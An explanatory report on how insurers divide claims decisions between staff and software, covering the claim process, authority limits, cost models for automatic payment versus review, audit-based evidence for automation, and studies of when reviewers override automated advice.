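# How insurance claims decisions are divided between people and AI

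## How an insurance claim is decided and where software takes part

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss or for medical care under a policy. To decide a claim, the insurer must determine whether the policy was in force, whether it covers what happened, whether the claimant's account is honest, and how much the insurer owes. Employees used to make all of these judgments. Insurers now also use software, which approves some claims outright, values others, flags some for investigation and sometimes refuses a claim. Staff still make some decisions themselves and review some of the software's decisions.

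The older process centres on the adjuster. An adjuster investigates claims, determines coverage, examines documents, inspects damage and often negotiates the settlement, according to *Chapter 18 Adjusters* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators. Staff and independent adjusters act for the insurer, while public adjusters act for the policyholder.

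### One household claim

Suppose a storm drops a tree through the roof of a house in California, and the tree lands on an eight-year-old washing machine. (The tree and the machine come from the California Department of Insurance's *Residential Property Claims Guide* (2023).)

The claim begins when the owner notifies the insurer of the damage by phone, through a website or through an agent. The insurer may ask for a "proof of loss", a formal statement of what the owner lost. State rules set deadlines from this point on. According to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Plan ahead*, for example, insurers in that state have 10 business days to acknowledge a claim and 30 days to finish investigating it, unless they reasonably cannot. Software often takes part at this first step by sorting claims and routing them to staff. This "triage" affects how much human attention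 a claim gets.

The next step is to check coverage. Friedland writes in the actuarial textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* that an adjuster first decides whether the reported claim falls under a valid policy. This means checking dates, exclusions, limits and the deductible (the part of the loss that the owner bears). Coverage also depends on the cause of the damage. A California home policy would generally pay for damage from rain that came in through a hole made by the wind, but would not pay for flood damage, even if the floor looks the same afterwards.

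Then the adjuster considers fraud. The task list in *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, an entry in the US government's occupational database O*NET, includes referring questionable claims to an investigator. Fraud software mostly makes the same kind of referral. A referral doesn't deny the claim, though it can delay payment.

Valuation starts with what adjusters call the scope of loss, which covers the degree of damage, the quality of the materials and the measurements. The estimate then adds quantities and prices. The policy determines which price the insurer pays. If an eight-year-old washing machine is destroyed, a replacement-cost policy pays for a new one of similar quality, while an actual-cash-value policy pays what the old one was worth. If a new machine costs $900 and the old one was worth $300, mistaking a replacement-cost policy for an actual-cash-value policy costs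 the owner $600.

The insurer also sets a reserve, the money it puts aside for what it still expects to pay. The adjuster opens the reserve as soon as the insurer may owe something, usually before the valuation is complete, and revises it later. Insurers set some reserves by formula. In Friedland's example, an insurer initially reserves $500 for every car-glass claim. Other reserves take judgement. Friedland imagines a $1 million malpractice policy where a lawyer sees an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying the full limit. On the same facts, one insurer would reserve $0, the most likely result; another $200,000, the expected value; and a third the whole $1 million.

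Finally, the insurer pays or denies the claim. The first cheque is often an advance. In California, a denial must be in writing, give specific reasons, and tell the claimant that the Department of Insurance can review it. Denials, reduced payments, and refusals to approve care are all adverse decisions, meaning decisions against the claimant.

An owner who disagrees can go to the claims manager, complain to the regulator, hire a lawyer or, in some cases, use mediation. The owner can also ask the insurer to reopen the claim if more damage turns up. Claims can go on for a long time. Friedland follows a car-accident claim that involved a dozen decisions. It began with a $15,000 reserve, closed, reopened, and after three years had cost $49,000, including legal and adjusting expenses.

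*2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarises answers from 194 home insurers to a survey by US regulators. Forty-four used machine-learning models for triage, 44 for subrogation (recovering money from whoever caused the loss), and 36 to evaluate images of damage. Only two used them to determine the settlement amount, compared with 50 companies in parallel surveys of car insurers. These counts are several years old and leave out simpler statistical models, so they are better evidence of where insurers first used software than of how much they use today.

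### Health claims and underwriting

In health insurance, the most important decision is often prior authorization, in which the insurer decides before a treatment whether to cover it. MACPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), describes the steps in its 2026 report to Congress, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*. A doctor's office submits clinical and administrative information. The insurer reviews it, then approves the request, approves less than the doctor asked for, asks for more documents, or denies the request.

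Some denials are administrative: the plan excludes the service, the doctor is outside the network, or the form is incomplete. Others are based on medical necessity, a judgement about whether the patient needs the care. Insurers assess medical necessity through utilization review, which can take place before, during or after care, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains. A patient with private coverage can appeal to the plan and then to an independent outside reviewer.

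Losing a dispute leaves a homeowner short of money, but a patient who loses one before treatment may go without the treatment. The medical question is also harder to reduce to a checklist than whether a policy was in force on a certain date, and most state laws on human review focus on it.

Underwriting is the decision to accept a risk and set its price. It comes before any claim, but a refused applicant has as much reason as a refused claimant to ask who made the decision. Gaffney found 91 home insurers using models in underwriting, mostly to verify details or to help refuse applications. About half of the models were automated.

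### Three kinds of software

Fixed rules are the oldest kind. MACPAC cites the federal definition of an algorithm in prior authorization as a flow chart of if-then statements, such as "if the patient has a certain diagnosis, approve the test." The $500 glass reserve is also a fixed rule. Anyone with access to the rule can trace why a claim came out as it did, and a rule goes wrong mainly in cases its writer did not foresee.

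A second kind of software learns patterns from past claims instead of following rules written by people. It uses those patterns to estimate, for example, how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or how a reviewer would have decided a request. Past decisions, including mistaken ones, become the standard for new ones. The choice of what to predict matters just as much. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. They greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had less access to care.

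The newest kind is the agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent carries out several steps in a row and can use other software to do so. Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, links seven agents to process claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imagined claim by Laura in Adelaide for AUD 250 after a 20-hour outage. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent oversees data security. Other agents check whether her policy covers spoiled food, whether weather records match her claim and whether there are signs of fraud. A payout agent works out the amount. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary, and a member of staff decides on the payment. The process takes less than five minutes from filing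 to the final human review.

Real systems mix these kinds of software. Allianz does not specify which of the seven agents run on a language model, and a coverage check could easily be a fixed rule inside an agent. MACPAC counts both rules and AI as automation, which seems right for asking who decides, because unsupervised rules can lead to a refused claim just as a neural network can.

### Five arrangements

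The kind of software leaves open how an insurer divides the work. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

1. *A person decides unaided.* An adjuster inspects the roof, works out the loss and writes the cheque.
2. *A person decides with advice.* A model estimates the damage from photographs, and the adjuster looks at its figure before settling on her own.
3. *Software proposes and a person approves.* The software puts the washing machine at $300, and a claims handler confirms or changes the amount.
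4. *Software pays and a person handles every possible denial.* A health plan's software approves scans that meet its criteria and sends every other request to a clinician.
5. *Software decides and people check afterwards.* The software pays or refuses small claims overnight, and staff reread a sample in the morning.

Nemo belongs to the third arrangement. A person's decision to depart from the software's recommendation in that arrangement is called an override. The fourth is common in health insurance, at least by insurers' own account. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed stressed that their tools do not deny requests and that a human reviews every denial. Approvals under the fourth arrangement can be fully automated decisions, which an insurer issues without a person looking at the individual case. The trade calls this straight-through processing. *Generating Real‐World Evidence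 From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for the fifth. The paper is about hospitals and clinics, but the same structure applies to insurance claims.

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" doesn't specify which decisions a person makes. Allianz applies it to Nemo, where a person makes every payment decision. MACPAC notes that people also use it for systems that approve requests on their own and refer only the rest to a person, who may never see the requests the system approved.

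The fourth arrangement can also miss underpayments. Software that pays $300 when the claimant was owed $900 has made an adverse decision, even though the file shows a payment. The arrangement protects claimants only if a person reviews reductions as well as outright denials. MACPAC's recommendations treat approval of less care than the doctor requested the same way as a denial.

### Authority limits

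An authority limit defines which claims an employee or system may decide alone, by amount or type. The practice is much older than AI. In PropertyCasualty360 (2015), a former casualty adjuster recalled carrying blank drafts, which work much like cheques, and being allowed to settle claims up to a dollar limit. Under a job description from the Missouri Office of Administration, senior claims specialists can likewise award benefits up to a preset amount.

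Insurers usually keep confidential how much each adjuster can approve. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog that takes the policyholder's side, puts the limit at a few thousand dollars for a new adjuster and perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 for an experienced one, with larger claims going to a supervisor, manager or committee. These figures are a practitioner's estimate, not survey results. According to the blog, claims manuals list the limits by role, claims systems enforce them through payment permissions, and auditors later check that the right person approved each payment. An insurer that lets software pay claims can set a limit for it in the same way.

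Software can repeat a mistake much faster than a junior employee, though, and a limit caps only the size of each mistake, not the number. An adjuster who wrongly deducts $100 from every claim can do so only as fast as she gets through files. Software that makes the same deduction on 5,000 storm claims costs the claimants $500,000 without any single payment coming near a limit.

A limit on what software can pay out does not stop it from denying a $40,000 claim, because a denial pays nothing. To restrict denials, the limit has to apply to the amount claimed, or the software must have no authority to deny claims. Allianz's Nemo handles only food claims under AUD 500, but that threshold determines which claims enter the system. Nemo has no authority to pay them, because Allianz staff make every payout decision.

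### The formal and the effective decision-maker

The formal decision-maker is the person or system that the insurer's rules assign to decide a claim, while the effective decision-maker is the one whose judgement actually determines the outcome.

These can come apart without any software. A field adjuster measures the damage and enters an estimate, and a manager who has never seen the house approves it. On paper the manager decides. If she signs whatever estimate arrives, the adjuster does. (The Property Insurance Coverage Law blog sees the manager as the real decision-maker, which is correct wherever managers actually send estimates back.)

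Suppose the weather check on Laura's claim looks up the wrong district and finds no storm. The audit agent reports a valid policy, no sign of fraud and no matching weather event, and recommends refusal. A reviewer who sees only this summary cannot tell that the district is wrong, so she refuses a claim she would have paid if the lookup had been correct. She signs the decision, but the weather lookup determined it. She could catch the error and make the decision herself if she also had Laura's address, the weather record and time to compare them.

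Allianz says that a claims professional is always responsible for a Nemo payout. Whether that person makes the decision in practice depends on what they see besides the summary, which Allianz doesn't specify. One way to find out would be to ask whether the reviewer would also have approved the opposite recommendation on the same facts, in which case the software is making the decision.

In the minutes of a December 2025 meeting published by NAIC (2025), one participant agreed that a regulatory tool under discussion should cover more than autonomous decisions, because AI may still influence decisions made by people.

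An insurer's ordinary records are not enough to determine whether staff or software is deciding claims. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when staff frequently agree with software, they may be relying on it appropriately or too much. Disagreement is also ambiguous. In one study they cite, AI and human staff separately extracted quality measures from hospital records, and in nearly half of the cases where they differed, the AI was right and the staff were wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend having someone adjudicate such disagreements to separate the software's errors from the reviewers'.

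## Models of where to draw the line and how to measure a shift

An insurer that uses software has to decide which claims a person reads before a decision goes out. One way is to add up the cost of each option, including its mistakes, and choose the cheaper one.

### Paying automatically or reviewing first

Take a claim for an amount L, and let p be the probability that it is payable, meaning that the insurer owes the money. (To keep things simple, the insurer owes either all of L or nothing.) If software pays every claim of this kind, its only possible mistake is to pay a claim that the insurer did not owe. This happens with probability 1 − p, so on average automatic payment costs

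(1 − p)L.

A reviewer catches some of those claims, but her time costs money and she makes mistakes of her own. Call the cost of her time h. She pays a share a of the claims that are not payable, and she denies a share b of the claims that are. Each wrong denial costs W, which can exceed L because it includes the claimant's hardship and the work of putting the mistake right. Review therefore costs

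h + a(1 − p)L + bpW.

The figures in the table are invented. In both columns, 95% of claims are payable, the reviewer pays 20% of the claims she should refuse, and she refuses 2% of the claims she should pay.

| | $400 claim | $20,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong denial (W) | $600 | $30,000 |
| **Automatic payment, total** | **$20** | **$1,000** |
| Review: reviewer's time (h) | $30 | $150 |
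| Review: wrong payments | $4 | $200 |
| Review: wrong denials | $11.40 | $570 |
| **Review, total** | **$45.40** | **$920** |

For the $400 claim, the reviewer's time alone costs more than the $20 that automatic payment loses, so review would not be worthwhile even if she made no mistakes. For the $20,000 claim, review costs $80 less than automatic payment. Most of the cost of review comes from wrong denials, however, so this result is sensitive to her error rate. If she wrongly denied 3% of payable claims instead of 2%, review would cost $1,205, which is more than automatic payment.

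The same formula gives an authority limit for the software, which depends on the reviewers' accuracy and the cost of review as well as the software's accuracy. W is 1.5 times L in both columns. At that ratio, review is cheaper when 0.04L is greater than h + 0.0285L, which means the claim is more than about 87 times the cost of reviewing it. If a review costs $30, software should pay claims up to about $2,600 on its own. If a review costs $150, the limit is about $13,000. If reviewers wrongly refuse more than about 2.8% of payable claims, no claim is large enough to justify a review.

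### Denying automatically

For a $400 claim that is probably not payable, with p at 5%, automatic denial costs 0.05W because it wrongly refuses the 5% of claimants who are owed money. Review costs $30 in time and $76 in wrong payments, plus 0.001W for the reviewer's wrong denials. Review is cheaper only if W exceeds about $2,160. If W is $600, as above, automatic denial costs $30 and review costs $106.60.

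The case for having people handle denials therefore depends on what W includes. For a $400 washing machine, W may be little more than $400. For a $400 scan, W may be $10,000 because a wrong denial can delay a diagnosis. Automatic denial then costs $500, compared with $116 for review.

Where to draw the line also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies $400 claims, one in ten of those claimants appeals, every appeal succeeds, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. For each wrong denial, the insurer then spends an average of $50 on appeals and keeps an average of $360 that it owed, a gain of $310. Lawsuits and lost customers would reduce that gain, but they would have to cost the insurer almost $2,500 per wrong denial before review paid for itself. A legislature, a regulator or the company's management has to decide whether the insurer should count the claimant's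 loss as its own, because the formula doesn't determine this.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models a similar conflict. Each hour, 50 patients contact an online service whose doctors can confirm an AI diagnosis in five minutes, with 90% accuracy, or make their own in ten, with 95% accuracy. At $2,000 per error, errors cost $10,000 an hour in the fast mode and $5,000 in the slow one. The slow mode needs nine doctors instead of five, which adds $800 an hour in wages. It also takes more effort, so doctors choose it only if they bear more than 60% of the loss from each error. The company makes them bear 40% and runs the fast mode, since shifting more of the loss onto them is expensive. The gap between the company's best policy and the best policy for everyone is about $1,600 an hour, and twice that when an error costs $4,000. The parameters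 are assumptions, chosen partly so that both modes would appear, so the direction of this result is more informative than its size.

### What fraud investigation adds to the calculation

The cost formula assumes that people file the same claims whatever the insurer does, which is doubtful for fraud. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) presents a cost model that allows claims to change with what the insurer does, and fits it to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer.

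In the study by Dionne and colleagues, an investigation cost €280 and the average claim was €1,284. Their model assumes investigators never make mistakes, so an investigation pays for itself when the chance of fraud is above 280/1,284, or about 22%. Only an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent, so investigating every claim would lose money. The study found 13 warning signs that predicted fraud and ranked all 8,192 combinations of them by how suspicious they were. The cheapest policy investigated 9.23% of files, which included 67% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones. It would save €21 million on 500,000 claims, on which fraud would total €51 million.

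That calculation leaves out deterrence. If people file fewer false claims when they expect an investigation, the insurer should also investigate some claims below the 22% mark, even though those investigations lose money on average. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A flat bonus for each fraud caught would also be a mistake, because investigators would concentrate on the easiest groups of claimants.

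This matters for software because a system that refers a claim only when the referral pays for itself will refer too few. However, about 19,000 of the investigated claims would be honest, and the model includes the insurer's €280 cost for each but not the claimant's wait. Counting that wait would favor fewer referrals.

### How much evidence automation needs

So far p has been a known number. In practice it's an estimate from software trained on older cases, and it can be wrong. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, separates how well the software ranks cases from whether there is enough recent evidence to let it act alone. A fraud score tends to blur the two.

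Deng's system approves cases with low scores, sends those in the middle to an analyst, and blocks those with high scores. Approval and blocking have separate error limits. In the main tests, on online payments, no more than 2% of automatically approved payments were allowed to be fraudulent, and no more than 5% of blocked payments were allowed to be legitimate. To check whether the system stays within these limits, analysts audit a random sample that includes cases the software would otherwise decide by itself. The sample must be random because the cases analysts usually see are the suspicious ones.

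If the auditors find no errors at all, the number of audits needed is

log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ)),

rounded up, where α is the error limit, δ is the accepted risk of authorizing software that breaks it, and ρ is an allowance for how far the error rate may have drifted since the audits. With a 2% limit, a 5% risk and no drift, 149 clean audits are enough. Allowing one percentage point for drift raises that to 299. Allowing two points makes the task impossible, because the allowance uses up the whole limit. (Deng's own tests need more audits than this, since they check many thresholds over many days.) Deng also proves that if nothing restricts how quickly errors can change, no amount of past evidence can guarantee today's error rate.

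On one day in the payments data, the evidence was 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, which had found 85 errors. The upper estimate of the error rate was 1.906%, just inside the limit, so the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. It could not block any. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the payments the software had approved. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

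Automatic blocking never qualified in either of the two payment datasets that Deng tested, but it did in a third dataset of cryptocurrency transactions. It qualified only if at least 95% of the cases it blocked were fraudulent, which is hard to achieve when fewer than 4% of payments are fraudulent. An insurer could similarly have good evidence for letting software pay claims but poor evidence for letting it refuse them, even if the insurer has no view on whether wrongly paying or wrongly refusing is worse.

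Audits also use up time that automation is supposed to save. In simulated audits of payments whose true status was already known, auditing 5% of payments left people reviewing 27.0% of them, because there was too little evidence to automate more. That share fell to 23.2% at a 10% audit rate but rose to 37.6% at 30%, with auditing making up most of the extra work. Denials are a harder problem for insurers, because a wrong denial that nobody appeals may never show up as an error.

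*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a related approach, in which an expert gets every case where the software's confidence is below a threshold. As cases come in, the system adjusts the threshold to keep the overall error rate under a cap.

### When a reviewer adds information

A reviewer's error rates, a and b, depend heavily on what information she has that the software lacks. Suppose the odds that a claim is fraudulent start at 1 to 10. The reviewer sees a photograph that multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 10, or a 29% chance. The fraud software has analysed the same photograph and flags the claim. If the reviewer treats the flag as fresh evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 10, or 62%. She now thinks the claim is probably fraudulent, although the flag is based on evidence she had already counted.

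Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model around this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Two independent sources can together provide much stronger evidence than one. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%, but only if the doctor and the AI are using different evidence.

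The important quantity is the overlap, λ, which is the share of the software's evidence that the person already has. The model measures the quality of a source by its precision, which rises as its typical error falls. Let t₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, t_H that of the person's evidence, t_A that of the software's, and T the sum of the three. The average squared errors are then:

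- person alone: 1/(t₀ + t_H)
- software alone: 1/(t₀ + t_A)
- person who sees the software's advice and ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λt_A/T²

The second part of the last formula is the penalty for overlap. In the table, t₀ and t_H are 1 and λ is 0.67, as in one of Amin and colleagues' illustrations, and the quality of the software varies.

| Precision of the software | Person alone | Software alone | Person with advice |
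|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 |

Weak software makes the person slightly less accurate. When the software is as accurate as the person, the two do better together than either does alone, and when it is more accurate, it does best by itself. If the overlap is below one half, the software's advice always helps the person. If the overlap is above 0.75 (with these values of t₀ and t_H), the pair is never the best choice, and the insurer should use whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

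An adjuster who has stood in the damaged kitchen has information that the software can't get from photographs. The imagined reviewer of Laura's spoiled-food claim saw only the audit agent's summary, so she had no information that the software lacked. In this model, such a reviewer always makes the result worse than the software alone, because she can count the same evidence twice.

The model also implies that software, as it improves, will eventually outperform a person who uses its advice, provided the person never learns to discount the evidence they share with the software. Someone who correctly combined the advice with their own judgment would never do worse with it than without it. Amin and colleagues suggest training software to predict what people miss, and leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research. Until someone measures it for claims, an insurer can use the model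 to explain why a review step fails, but not to predict which of its steps will fail.

### How hard the reviewer looks

People also adjust their effort to the software. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization that gives the final say to either an employee or an AI. In a simple version, the AI finds the answer with probability E. An employee with the final say works hard enough to find it with probability 1 − Eβ, where β measures how satisfied she is with the AI's choice. If the AI has the final say, she works less hard and finds it with probability 1 − E.

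With E at 0.8 and β at 0.5, those probabilities are 60% and 20%, so formal authority keeps her working. But if β is 1, meaning the AI's choice suits her as well as her own, both are 20% and her authority makes no difference. This is one way the formal and the effective decision-maker can differ without anyone breaking a rule. Better software lowers her effort in every case, and Athey and colleagues show that an organization can sometimes do better with software that is less reliable than it could be, because its staff stay alert.

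The decline can be abrupt. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In the main illustration, she gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. She is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, she either does the task herself or passes on the AI's answer unchecked, which gives her 3.1 on average. When the effort of doing the task subtracts 1.3, doing it herself gives her 3.2, so she does the work. When the effort subtracts 1.5, doing it herself gives her 3.0, so she passes on the AI's answer every time.

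Her employer's figure drops from about 7.1 to 4.9, because the employer has more at stake in each result. The effort of doing the work herself has risen by only 0.2, and neither her attitude nor the software has changed. At an insurer, a slightly longer form or a few more files a day could be enough to cause the same sudden shift in a worker. Real staff vary, so a whole department would probably shift less suddenly than one worker in the model.

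### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Reviewers who stop checking will probably override the software less often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. An override rate above zero is harder to interpret because it can reflect either good or poor oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

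In another invented example, software makes 10,000 recommendations, and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers override 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, for a total of 780 overrides. A year later there are only 432. The table shows two explanations for the drop.

| | First year | Later, if the software improved | Later, if review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
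| Wrong ones that reviewers catch | 600 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
| Right ones that reviewers reverse | 180 (2%) | 192 (2%) | 132 (1.47%) |
| **Overrides** | **780** | **432** | **432** |
| **Wrong final outcomes** | **580** | **352** | **832** |

The override rate is 4.32% in both cases, but claimants and the insurer are much better off in one and much worse off in the other.

Psychologists have a standard way to analyze such a number, called signal detection theory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, like watching a radar screen for aircraft. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the theory to measure separately how well a person distinguishes errors from correct outputs and how much evidence she wants before she objects. The weaker reviewers in the table have become worse at telling errors from correct outputs and more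 reluctant to object. If they had only become more reluctant, they would have mistakenly reversed about 0.2% of correct recommendations, not 1.47%. Encouraging them to speak up would therefore not be enough to restore their old performance. They would also need more time or better information.

Rereading the overrides to see how many were justified would mislead an insurer trying to find out which explanation is true. If the software improved, 44% of the overrides are mistakes, compared with only 31% if review weakened. The share is higher when the software improves because there are fewer real errors left for reviewers to catch.

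Rereading the files where the reviewer *agreed* with the software works much better. If the software improved, 1.7% of those agreements contain an error, compared with 7.3% if review weakened. A random sample of 500 would therefore contain roughly 8 errors in the first case and 37 in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

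### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

A more direct method is to mix real files with seeded cases, which are test files with a known right answer. If the seeded cases carry wrong recommendations, the share that reviewers correct is an estimate of the reviewers' catch rate.

A sample of 100 is enough to separate the two explanations above. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70% (at 95% confidence). If they correct 30, it is probably between 21% and 39%. A smaller decline, such as from 60% to 50%, could easily be chance with 100 files a year. An insurer would need about 385 files each year to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

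The catch rate also makes the override rate useful again. Let k be the catch rate, f the share of right recommendations that reviewers reverse, and N the number of recommendations. The number of wrong recommendations is then

(overrides − fN) / (k − f).

For the later year, with k at 30% and f at 1.47%, this gives about 1,000 wrong recommendations, as it should. Allowing for the sampling error in k, the range is roughly 760 to 1,460, which is wide but rules out the 400 the insurer would expect if its software had improved.

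Seeded cases are a poor way to measure f. If reviewers reverse 2% of correct recommendations, 100 seeded files with correct recommendations would produce about two reversals, too few to detect a drop to 1.47%. Rereading real overrides gives a better estimate because there are hundreds of them.

The measured catch rate also depends on how realistic the test files are. If the planted errors are cruder than the software's real ones, the rate will look too high, and a reviewer who recognizes a test will check it more carefully than usual. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly because they also give reviewers practice in finding something wrong. Catch rates of 0% or 100% should be rare. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for instance, people caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some.

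### Signals that decisions are moving

Catch rates take effort to collect, and outsiders seldom see them. Other measures can suggest that software has begun to make decisions that people used to make, but each can also change for harmless reasons.

| Signal | Change that suggests a shift to software | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated share | More claims go through without a person looking | A storm brings in many small, simple claims |
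| Authority limit | Software may settle larger claims alone | Prices or reviewers' wages have risen |
| Overrides by direction | Staff rarely turn denials into payments but still turn payments into denials | The software now recommends fewer wrong denials |
| Catch rate | Reviewers correct fewer seeded errors | The new test files are harder |
| Minutes per file | Reviewers spend less time on each claim | Software now collects the documents for them |
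| Caseload | Each reviewer receives more files | The files are simpler |
| Overturn rate (share of appealed denials that are reversed) | Appeals reverse more denials | More people with strong cases appeal |
| Staff per claim | The insurer employs fewer claims staff for the same work | Data entry and phone work have disappeared |

The fully automated share is probably the easiest of these to obtain but among the hardest to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison from *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents together with their human reviewers. Two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. An insurer that replaced the first system with the second could cut human review by about a quarter without losing reliability.

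The automated share can also change by chance. In Deng's test on European card payments, changing which files were randomly drawn for audit moved the share from about 33% to about 96%, with the same payments and software.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs the system routes to people. If an insurer stops sending easy claims to staff, the remaining files are harder, so minutes per file go up and the override rate probably does too, even if reviewers are no more careful than before. A fair comparison over time has to use claims of the same type and size.

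The authority limit, at least, can be checked against the cost formula. With the invented figures used earlier, if the cost of a review rises from $30 to $36, the insurer can justify raising the software's limit from about $2,600 to about $3,100. If it doubles the limit while wages and prices rise by 20%, it needs another reason, such as evidence that the software has become more accurate.

The direction of overrides matters because the overall rate can hide a change in it. An insurer's override rate might hold steady at 5% even though its staff have stopped reversing wrong denials and instead spend their time reducing payments that the software got right. The software then effectively decides which claims are denied. An insurer can check for this with seeded cases if half of them contain a wrong denial and half a wrong payment.

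Minutes per file and caseload are most useful together. If a careful reading takes 12 minutes and a reviewer has seven hours a day for reading, she can read 35 files. If she closes 70, she has either given each file half the time it needs or skipped half of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs and, if there is too little, letting the machine act only within strict preset bounds. Falling minutes per file are good news if the catch rate stays the same, because the software has then saved the reviewer work, but if the catch rate also falls, she is probably skimming.

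In Xiao's model, waits are modest until staff are busy about 80% of the time, and then they increase steeply. A department that handles a 10% increase in caseload without trouble one year may develop a long queue after the next 10%, and its reviewers will be tempted to clear the queue by agreeing with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that where reviewers are measured by how many files they complete, overriding the software must not harm their careers.

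The overturn rate depends on who appeals, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong denials. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong. Twenty people appeal and 16 win, so the overturn rate is 80% and 84 wrong denials stand. The next year the insurer makes just as many wrong denials but explains the appeal process properly, and 100 people appeal and 50 win. The overturn rate falls to 50%, although the insurer has corrected about three times as many wrong denials. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that some people may stay silent because they don't know how to object or fear that objecting will count against them. It asks for checks on whether the procedure is accessible and whether a different person really re-examines the case.

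Staff per claim is the slowest of these signals and the easiest for outsiders to misread. An insurer can automate answering phones, typing in invoices and booking inspections, and so need fewer staff, without changing who decides claims. The number of people with authority to reverse a denial, divided by the number of denials, would be far more informative.

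## Experiments on when people override automated advice

The models above used invented catch rates. Measuring real ones takes an experiment or a long workplace record, and few published studies of either kind seem to involve people who decide insurance claims. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, fraud analysts, judges and others who see a recommendation and then make the final decision.

Older laboratory work found that people rely on algorithms both too little and too much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes findings that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often abandoned it, even when it was still better than the human alternative. In other experiments, lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes a study in which experienced forecasters gave an algorithm's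 advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they are allowed to adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the allowed adjustment hardly matters. Giving staff the right to override software can therefore make them more willing to follow it.

### Insurance physicians and fraud analysts

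The experiment closest to claims review is a small study, *Use of a Decision Support Tool on Prognosis of Work Ability* (Louwerse, Huysmans and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 29 insurance physicians, who assess disability benefit claims at the Dutch social security institute. Each physician read six cases based on real files and predicted whether the claimant's ability to work would improve, worsen or stay the same over the next year. The physicians then saw a statistical model's prediction and could revise their own.

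The doctors made 174 predictions. Of these, 82 matched the model's from the start, and the doctors kept all of those. They changed 20 of the other 92 and kept 72, though disagreeing with the model lowered their confidence in those 92 predictions from 7.0 to 6.0 on a ten-point scale. In one case, the model predicted that a 58-year-old man who had had a cerebral bleed would get worse. Of the 29 doctors, 28 disagreed, and only two of them changed their prediction.

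The doctors' final predictions agreed with the model 58% of the time, an override rate of 42%. But the model had changed only 11% of the predictions. Anyone who judged its influence by final agreement alone would greatly overestimate it, because the doctors would have given most of the matching answers anyway.

The study measures agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the 28 doctors or the model was right about the man with the bleed. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them harder to influence than an adjuster who sees the software's figure first. The model used only facts already in the case descriptions, so its advice gave the doctors no new evidence.

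*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* used a similar before-and-after design with general practitioners, and also measured whether their decisions were appropriate. The doctors decided whether to refer patients, saw an algorithm's estimate of the cancer risk, and decided again. Of 3,140 decisions, 63% were appropriate before the doctors saw the estimate and 68% afterwards, which still left almost a third inappropriate or uncertain.

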